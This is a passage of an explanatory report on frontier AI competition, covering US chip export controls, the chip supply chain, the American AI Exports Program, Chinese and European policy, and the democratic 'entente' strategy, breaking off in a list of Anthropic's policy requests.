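# Export controls, safety testing and allied strategy in the competition over frontier AI

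## How frontier AI became a contest between governments

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these are the largest systems behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, with a few Chinese models some months behind. Since 2022 governments have increasingly treated leadership in this technology as a strategic asset. The United States restricts foreign sales of the chips that train such models, and in June 2026 it briefly extended the restriction to two of the models themselves. China is building up its own chip industry and has a national plan to spread AI through its economy. Companies in Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produce almost none of the leading models, but some of these places make things that are indispensable for building advanced chips.

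A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, code and images through the model and adjusts the weights until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens, do many such multiplications at once, which is why they have become the standard hardware for both jobs (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

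Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, is the scarce input. According to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, large models' demand for it doubles every six to ten months. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski report that staying at the frontier becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year. They put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power used for frontier AI at about 90 per cent. With costs rising that fast, few other states can hope to catch up by spending.

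Developers also differ in what they release. Most of the leading American companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Many Chinese companies publish theirs, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models without asking the developer. A government can order a company to cut foreign customers off from a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Secrecy also has limits, because rivals can train their own models on a closed model's outputs to copy its abilities, a practice called distillation.

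### Who makes the chips

The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before reaching the final customer. The estimate appears in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export law by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

Chip production begins with design. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres and leaves the manufacturing to others. Its American rivals AMD and Intel sell comparable chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12 per cent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI work, but Nvidia still dominated the market. They attribute much of this to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has far wider support from outside software than the alternatives do. China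 also has chip designers, led by Huawei, but their best products still trail Nvidia's.

The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies by printing circuits onto thin discs of silicon. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's advanced GPUs, some using processes tailored to Nvidia. China's main foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, struggle to produce advanced chips in large volumes without too many defects.

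The reason is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto the silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths give finer patterns. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Chinese foundries cannot buy them. According to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, these foundries use older machines and build up each fine pattern in several passes, which spoils more chips and makes each good one more expensive. Foundries also need other kinds of machines. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply some of them. Japan is also an important supplier, and its government's 2023 licence requirement covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

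A GPU also has to fetch its data from separate memory chips, and a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem with a very wide connection to the processor. The need for better memory is growing, because the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs has doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory have taken more than three years to double. South Korean and American manufacturers lead in memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Chinese firms already make an older generation, HBM2, and have announced plans to ship the next one by 2026.

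Finally, operators wire together tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. The American position here rests on money. In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion within the year, by Chan's count. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. However, a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the chip controls do not prevent this offshore compute access, as long as the user is not under sanctions and the data centre is in an unrestricted country.

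The United States has chip design, much of the chipmaking machinery industry and the largest stock of data centres, but it lacks advanced fabrication and EUV lithography. If Washington controlled only goods that leave American ports, a Chinese buyer could in principle order everything from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. American governments have therefore pressed allies to adopt similar rules and stretched American law to cover goods made elsewhere.

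### How an export control works

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Exporters can usually apply for a licence, which officials grant or refuse after considering the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

In the United States, the power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act gave a firm statutory basis to a system that had come to rely on emergency economic powers, and added a new focus on emerging technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They cover "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods with possible military uses, and some less sensitive military items. The State Department licenses weapons. CSIS sorts the controls relevant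 to AI into four kinds.

| Kind of control | What triggers the licence requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List-based | The item, through its entry on the Commerce Control List | AI chips above a set performance (October 2022) |
| End-user | The buyer, by name, through the Entity List | Huawei; the memory maker YMTC; the equipment maker Naura |
| End-use | The purpose, even for an item on no list | Anything for making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below in China (October 2022) |
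| Services | The work of US companies and citizens, whatever the origin of the goods | Helping a Chinese foundry to make advanced chips (October 2022) |

The Entity List is the bluntest of these controls because it applies to any company named on it. BIS added 140 companies on 2 December 2024. The services control relies on the boldest legal interpretation. Earlier rules of this type had dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and BIS brought chips under them by judging that help with advanced chip production could amount to support for such weapons.

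A list-based control on chips needs a number, and the number is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC stands for the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b for the bit length of the numbers. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the score is trillions of operations per second times bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so a designer gains no scoring advantage by switching to shorter numbers. If a chip handles several formats, its highest score counts.

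The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. To protect its large Chinese business, Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with slower connections. They were legal to sell to China until the US Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023. By January 2025 the test for the most tightly controlled class no longer included connection speed. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon) of at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling larger numbers of small, efficient chips.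 It is disputed whether these controls have kept Chinese AI behind. Chips above the threshold can still sometimes be sold. In December 2025 Washington agreed to exports of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in return for 25 per cent of the sales.

These controls reach factories in Taiwan only because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is itself such a product. A GPU that a Taiwanese foundry makes with American tools can therefore need an American licence to go to China, even if it never enters the United States. The first Trump administration had already used controls on foreign production to cut Huawei off from TSMC. In December 2024 BIS went further and claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chips. CSIS concludes that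 in effect every chip in the world qualifies, since a chip made with American machines counts as US-origin for this purpose.

BIS can also act without a general rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a named item. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent such a letter to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski regard this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. An earlier measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

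### What each government hopes to win

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay hostile to chip export controls, traces the idea of using chips as the point of pressure to AI safety researchers rather than trade officials. These researchers included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, whose 2018 report on malicious uses of AI singled out compute as a key factor. They worried about misuse by anyone, but according to the essay, policy circles in Washington narrowed that worry to China around 2021 and 2022. Clark helped found Anthropic, which has since urged the US government to keep its chip controls strict. Anthropic has a financial interest in that advice because its Chinese competitors need the chips.

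US policy officially changed on 16 September 2022, when Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, set aside the practice of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The October export controls followed three weeks later. Sullivan also named AI among the computing technologies that would matter most, though his statement about the lead referred to chips, not AI models. He expected these computing technologies to yield new military and intelligence capabilities as well as economic growth.

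Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, shifted the discussion from chips to AI itself. "We're a couple years ahead of China," she said in December 2023. "No way are we going to let them catch up." By April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones in overall benchmark performance. These figures measure different things, and a country can be many years behind in lithography while only a few months behind in models. Sullivan measured the lead in generations of chips, Raimondo gave a politician's round number for AI and chip design together, and Chan compared the test results of finished models.

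According to The Cairo Review, many in Washington believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, will gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. If they are right, even a lead of a few months in model capability could be extremely valuable. If AI instead spreads like electricity, with the gains going to whoever uses it most widely, such a lead is worth much less.

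JD Vance, the US vice-president, described a more commercial prize at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). American AI was to remain "the gold standard", and the United States "the partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said; it would be won with power plants and chip factories. This is a contest for export markets and the industrial base behind them. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Vance mentioned as work in progress, later set out a programme for this contest. He also kept the security argument, promising to close off adversaries' routes to advanced AI. Associated Press (2025) reported a three-way rift at the summit between American deregulation,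 European rules and Chinese state-backed expansion. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement there, but the United States did not.

China's main AI policy document, the opinions on the "AI+" initiative, focuses on the use of AI. The State Council, the country's cabinet, completed the opinions on 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), translated into English by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out a policy to speed up the adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society up to 2035. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists the targets: over 70 per cent adoption of new AI applications such as smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90 per cent by 2030, and an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. China Daily's *China issues guideline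 to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists the fields covered, which include science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and global cooperation.

Chan infers that Chinese policymakers are running several races, in efficiency, adoption and robotics, rather than aiming at AGI. Critics of the race metaphor rely heavily on this inference, but his own testimony includes reasons to be cautious about it. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of AGI, China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American controls, above all in semiconductors. Factories and frontier laboratories would both benefit from a domestic supply of advanced chips, so the adoption targets are weak evidence of what Beijing would do with more compute.

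European governments at first wanted a place in the AI industry. The French hosts of the Paris summit hoped it would draw investment and make the region a credible contender, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron advertised his country's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". By the summer of 2026 his concern had shifted. After the letter to Anthropic, he warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski relate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treats AI chiefly as a matter of defence. In 2026 it said publicly that defenders must adopt AI at least as fast as their adversaries adopt it for attack. To do that, a country needs dependable access to the best models, whether or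 not its own companies make them.

As they competed, governments also created bodies to test frontier models, and later changes to the names of these bodies reflect a change in mood. In 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the first in an international series, and set up an AI Safety Institute. The United States founded an institute of the same name, and a network of similar institutes followed. In 2025 both countries renamed their institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. A translator's note by CSET explains that in English, safety means protection from accidental harm and security means protection from deliberate harm. The new British name therefore emphasises hostile use, while the American one avoids both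 words and uses industry terms instead. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both, so the same shift would barely show in the name of a Chinese institute. The two bodies continued testing under their new names, and in July 2026 they jointly published an assessment of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could carry out cyberattacks.

### Four positions

Governments and their advisers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some hold that the United States should keep the largest lead it can, in both models and the chips they run on, and persuade the rest of the world to build on American technology. Others want the lead to belong to a democratic bloc of the United States and its allies, with no fixed membership, that would pool its control of the chip supply chain and share the benefits. A third group, strongest in countries that depend on American models, argues for sovereign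 AI, which means that an ally controls enough of its own capacity, at one or more layers from chips to deployed models, that no foreign government can cut it off. A fourth group argues that Washington and Beijing should stop treating AI as a race that one of them can win, and should instead negotiate common safety rules and limits on their rivalry.

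## The case for American leadership

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI through its own strength. It expects other countries to build on American chips and models because no one else's are as good, and it expects American security and safety standards to spread with them. The companies that sell this technology mostly agree, and they stand to profit from the policy. Some security analysts in Washington also agree, though many of them disagree with the chipmakers about sales to China.

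### How a lead would spread American practice

The argument starts with hardware. The United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, according to *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, an essay by Chung, a former US intelligence officer. That lead would matter less if everyone could catch up by using less compute. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, but Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that these efficiency gains help leaders as well as followers.

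A follower can soon match any particular model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. But the leader can use its savings and extra chips to build a better model, serve more users, and run the experiments that produce the next round of savings. Egan therefore expected the gap in ability to widen if technical trends held and chip controls increasingly hindered China. In April 2026, Chan estimated the gap at several months or more on benchmarks, which is not clearly wider than Egan's four months. The comparison is rough, though, because Egan's figure comes from a single pair of models.

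Selling AI abroad can also give the United States influence over the standards other countries follow. Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, is meant to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. A health service that runs on an American cloud has trained its staff and arranged its security around that cloud, so it has good reason to keep following the supplier's standards. Washington can also attach conditions to a sale. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American security terms that included removing Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical analysis from Shanghai.

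Such conditions spread security practices abroad more easily than laws. In July 2026 the European Commission was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports. A European hospital can run an American model and still answer to European regulators.

Buyers also have to trust the product, which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, promotes as "trusted". Supporters of American leadership want that trust to come from security testing. Specialists at CAISI check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, which gives customers some assurance without a general licensing law. Supporters argue that heavier regulation would waste the American lead, because Chinese competitors could catch up while paperwork delayed American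 developers.

The administration has not kept to this itself. Axios observed that by July 2026 Trump backed an ad hoc licensing regime that created its own regulatory uncertainty, and that government concerns had forced OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its programme, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In a statement at the front, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The whole position rests on a premise in the introduction that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards.

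*White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under innovation, the plan recommends removing federal rules that hinder AI and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also favours open-weight models, partly because they could become a standard that businesses and researchers worldwide build on. The infrastructure pillar is mainly about faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply.

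The plan's international pillar calls for exporting the full American "stack", from chips to finished applications, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that countries that cannot get this technology from the United States will turn to its rivals. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, including checks on where chips are, and for government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The plan says allies should adopt American controls and should not sell China what American firms may not. If they make such sales, it suggests that Washington use the foreign direct product rule and tariffs to make them comply.

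Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said in the White House's 2025 announcement of America's AI Action Plan that the plan would ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". The plan makes recommendations and changes no law. Executive Order 14320, issued the same day, turned its recommendation on exports into a programme.

### The American AI Exports Program

The order told the Commerce Department to find groups of companies that could sell complete AI systems abroad and help them do so. The department's International Trade Administration asked industry for comments in October 2025 and announced a call for proposals on 16 March 2026, with applications open from 1 April to 30 June. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers foreign buyers a "full-stack" package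 without a particular customer in view. The package must cover five layers.

| Layer | What it includes | Main condition on suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51 per cent US content by value satisfies the content test |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No member based in, or majority-controlled from, a "country of concern" |
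| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51 per cent American, with no ownership interest from a country of concern |
| Security | Protection of the models and systems | As for data |
| Applications | Software for a field such as health, finance or defence | As for data |

"Country of concern" is a legal category that includes China. The lead company, called the anchor member, must be American, with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. Foreign companies may join as ordinary members. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the main share of the hardware, or the model itself, but only in a package for its own country. Commerce calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises". For example, a French model could in principle go into a package for France but not into one for Germany.

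The hardware test counts manufacturing value that originates in the United States, but a Taiwanese foundry makes Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. Commerce therefore treats 51 per cent as a presumption, and a package that falls short can still qualify. An American company may also build its package on another country's open-weight model if it does the deployment, security and support work itself. The model cannot come from a country of concern, which excludes Chinese models regardless of price or quality.

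Each applicant had to name its target markets and foreign competitors, explain who would build and run the system, and say what federal help it wanted. It also had to describe its cybersecurity measures and the standards they would meet. Exports are supposed to spread American practice through this requirement, for which the call names the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology or a comparable one suited to the buyer's market. The call's four selection criteria do not mention testing the model for dangerous abilities. The programme is therefore stronger evidence that American security standards will spread than that American safety practice will.

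Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had meant to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete. It announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November, four and a half months after applications closed. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Also on 16 November, BIS issued its offshore computing rule, which requires a licence for chips bound for some foreign data centres, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

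American commercial diplomats show foreign buyers a menu of designated packages. Sellers of these packages may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The Commerce Department does not guarantee any of these benefits or the approval of a licence. From 30 November, companies could also apply for "on-demand" status, which covers a single deal and only the layers needed for it.

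Before the designations, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The selection rules allow this. Commerce prefers markets where American help could tip a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, but it may designate a package for any market, and it set no limit on the number of packages. Salesforce, a software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). It did not need the programme to start exporting, though federal backing may win it more customers.

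The largest announced deals have been agreements between governments. In May 2025 the administration agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, alongside plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, according to Fudan University, Commerce authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, or 7 per cent of one year's allowance for the UAE alone. In late November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reported an agreement to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Such announcements show that rich buyers want American chips, but they are little evidence of deliveries, because they only give permission to sell. The Gulf agreements of 2025 came before Commerce had chosen any consortium for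 the exports programme, so they are not evidence that the programme works.

### Whether to sell chips to China

People who agree that the United States should lead disagree sharply about China's access to American chips. Nvidia and some officials argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Fudan University associates this approach with investors turned officials such as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who favour wide exports partly because they strengthen Nvidia's CUDA platform. Developers who write their software for CUDA find it hard to switch to Huawei's chips. When Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei also earns less and has fewer users to help it improve. A complete ban could speed up China's search for substitutes, whereas limits on the quantity and power of the chips might keep China behind in the long term.

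Nvidia has a great deal of money at stake in this argument. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Nvidia would therefore have reason to make the argument whether or not it is right.

Chung argues that selling chips to China arms a rival, because the United States cannot take them back and their owners can use them for military work or surveillance. He expects China to build up its own chip industry whatever the United States sells. If China needs American computing power, he would rather American cloud companies rent it out, because they could end the service in a crisis. His claim that chip sales also fund China's effort to become independent is weaker, since the Chinese buyers are the ones paying.

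The two sides are partly describing different kinds of dependence. CUDA ties developers to future Nvidia chips, but only while Nvidia keeps selling to them. Chung is concerned with chips already delivered, which keep working after sales stop. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether being able to buy American chips would slow China's own programme. Beijing's investment suggests the effect would be small. Egan reports that the state has put close to $100 billion into its main semiconductor fund. Individual Chinese companies may still prefer Nvidia chips if they can get them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both sides can cite this remark, which shows that Chinese developers want American hardware and that going without it holds them back.

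In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. Fudan University reports that Egan and her CNAS colleague James Sanders called this an excessive concession. Egan wants to promote American technology almost everywhere else, but she rejects the argument that the US should sell chips to China to keep it dependent on them.

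### What Washington asks of allies

Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump White House no longer considers shared values and common security interests enough to hold an alliance together, and now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. He criticised Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped for environmental reasons.

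The UAE does well by this measure because it has capital and electricity. According to Fudan University, the country promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In early 2026 BIS drafted a rule that would have made such exchanges routine. According to leaked details, it would have required buyers of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to make a "matching investment" in American AI, and their governments to give security assurances. Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, objected that the draft applied worldwide and looked like leverage over allies rather than a security measure. A White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's policy, and the administration withdrew it in March.

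The practical case for judging allies by what they contribute is that American data centres are short of power and American chip designers depend on factories and machines abroad, so a partner that supplies electricity or equipment relieves a real constraint. Egan partly follows this logic in choosing partners, and would bring in Australia and Britain to help the United States get around its bottlenecks at home. However, she would base access to the most advanced technology on trust, not on the size of a country's investment. She would treat Australia and Britain as trusted partners at the frontier, while most countries would get computing power some way below it. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, she wants safeguards to ensure that they never overtake the United States in compute.

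### Dependence without guarantees

A country that accepts the American offer relies on permission that Washington can withdraw. Washington did so in June 2026, and its letter to Anthropic led the company to shut off its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions but kept the power to restore them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, faults American policy for assuming that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access. It describes a backlash among businesses and middle powers, and growing interest in open-weight models, which cost much less and which no foreign government can switch off. China is a leading supplier of these models, so a shutdown meant to protect American technology can push customers towards Chinese ones.

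The best reply is that buyers have few alternatives to American suppliers and keep dealing with them. China still struggles to make advanced chips, so it cannot supply the world. Weeks after the shutdown, the European Commission wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The European Union had also just joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, and Qatar made its chip deal that autumn. A year before the shutdown, Egan proposed ways to make reliance on American suppliers easier to accept. Suppliers could use technical methods that keep a customer's data private, and better access to useful applications could leave fewer countries wanting their own frontier computing.

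This reply is more convincing for chips than for closed models. A GPU in an ally's own data centre will normally go on working after a quarrel with Washington, which protects the ally, though the same feature worries Chung when the buyer is China. An ally can lose access to a closed model overnight. Privacy technology does not prevent that, and Egan's proposals include no binding promise of continued access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls, so that they apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the American developers, said that governments had already decided to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

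## The case for a lead shared by democracies

Under the American offer, allies can buy the technology, but the United States government writes the rules. A second group of strategists wants democratic allies to help write them. They want a bloc of democracies to share the lead in frontier AI, deny authoritarian rivals access to the chip supply chain, and then offer terms to everyone else from a position of strength. The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called this an "entente strategy" in 2024. His company sells frontier models and would profit from much of what he proposes.

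### The entente strategy

The phrase comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about health, poverty and work. Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no comparable reason for it to favour democracy or peace. AI is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and autocrats rely on both. He concluded that democracies would have to secure a good outcome themselves.

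In Amodei's plan, democracies gain a clear but perhaps temporary advantage in AI by securing the supply chain, building quickly, and blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They use this advantage to achieve military superiority, and they offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for support. This isolates the remaining adversaries until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American initiative that promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. At best, he wrote, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

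Amodei called this strategy his current guess and noted that RAND, an American research organisation, was about to publish a paper on roughly the same one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who also write for RAND, disagree with it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, they argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

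One part of the 2024 essay makes the bargain harder for Beijing to accept. Amodei hoped that democracies would also use their better AI to get uncensored information past autocratic governments, and that dissidents would carry an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Beijing would be taking its share of the benefits from countries that hoped to loosen its hold on power, which gives it a strong reason to keep paying for its own chips.

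### Preparing for hostile AI

Amodei said little about what the allied governments would do together. Two months later, the Hoover Institution at Stanford published a more detailed plan by four Americans: Philip Zelikow, a Hoover fellow; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

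*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes product safety from defence. A product test looks for ways customers could misuse a company's model. Defence requires knowing what a hostile state could do with a model it had trained for harm, perhaps on military or criminal data that no company has. To find out, government evaluators would sometimes have to build dangerous models themselves. They would need computing power and staff from the frontier companies, so the plan gives governments an interest in keeping those companies profitable.

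Zelikow and colleagues would keep the most sensitive work in a small circle that grew out of the partnership between the British and American testing institutes. This circle would not automatically include the rest of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A larger group could include the countries that dominate chip hardware outside China, which they list as the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. If China created a safety institute, it would also be welcome in a broad suppliers' group, much as nuclear rivals are members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China would also keep its place in wider scientific exchanges.

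Zelikow and colleagues were cautious about regulation. Under their plan, governments would first publish voluntary guidance, which could protect companies that followed it from some legal liability, and turn it into technical standards as the research matured. But they wanted governments to be able to judge risks independently, and they opposed publishing a frontier model's weights before an independent evaluation. They left open whether testing should become compulsory.

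### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) turned the strategy into requests to the US government. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028, meaning systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". The paper divides the competition into four fronts, rather than describing it as a race with a finish line, and compares two possible futures on those fronts.

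| Front | If Washington acts | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence: who develops the most capable models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption: who makes the best use of AI in business and government | Adoption brings unprecedented economic growth | China puts slightly weaker models to better use through its "AI+" policies |
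| Global distribution: whose AI the world economy runs on | American AI dominates, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba win customers with cheap, adequate systems, especially in poorer countries |
| Resilience: who stays politically stable through the economic transition | Not worked out | Not worked out |

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front in the competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. Anthropic sets resilience aside, although a country with the best models could still lose much of the benefit to mass unemployment or political unrest.

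Anthropic uses its own Mythos Preview model to illustrate why a lead in model capability matters. It released the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had reached that level first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese state could have used the same ability to break into American infrastructure. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, China would not have an equivalent of a new American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to repair their systems and write rules. Anthropic adds that a close race could discourage careful testing, and that talks with China on safety would go best from a position of strength.

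Anthropic says only that it "may be possible to lock in" such a lead, and does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the rate mentioned earlier, a country with one-eleventh of the compute would need about 3.5 halvings (log₂ 11), or roughly 28 months, to reach the same ability. The wait would be shorter if China's stock of chips grew in the meantime, and longer if the new methods were slow to reach the country.

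However, the United States already has nearly that large an advantage in chips. The same calculation would put Chinese models more than two years behind today, but Chan estimated a gap of several months or more. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to Chinese developers' use of smuggled chips, offshore compute and distillation. If that is right, closing these routes should lengthen the American lead considerably. If Chinese developers keep up mainly through good engineering, or by learning from American results what is possible, closing the routes will achieve much less.

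The paper's three requests follow from Anthropic's explanation:

- Washington should close the loopholes in the chip controls by acting against smuggling, offshore compute access and gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement.
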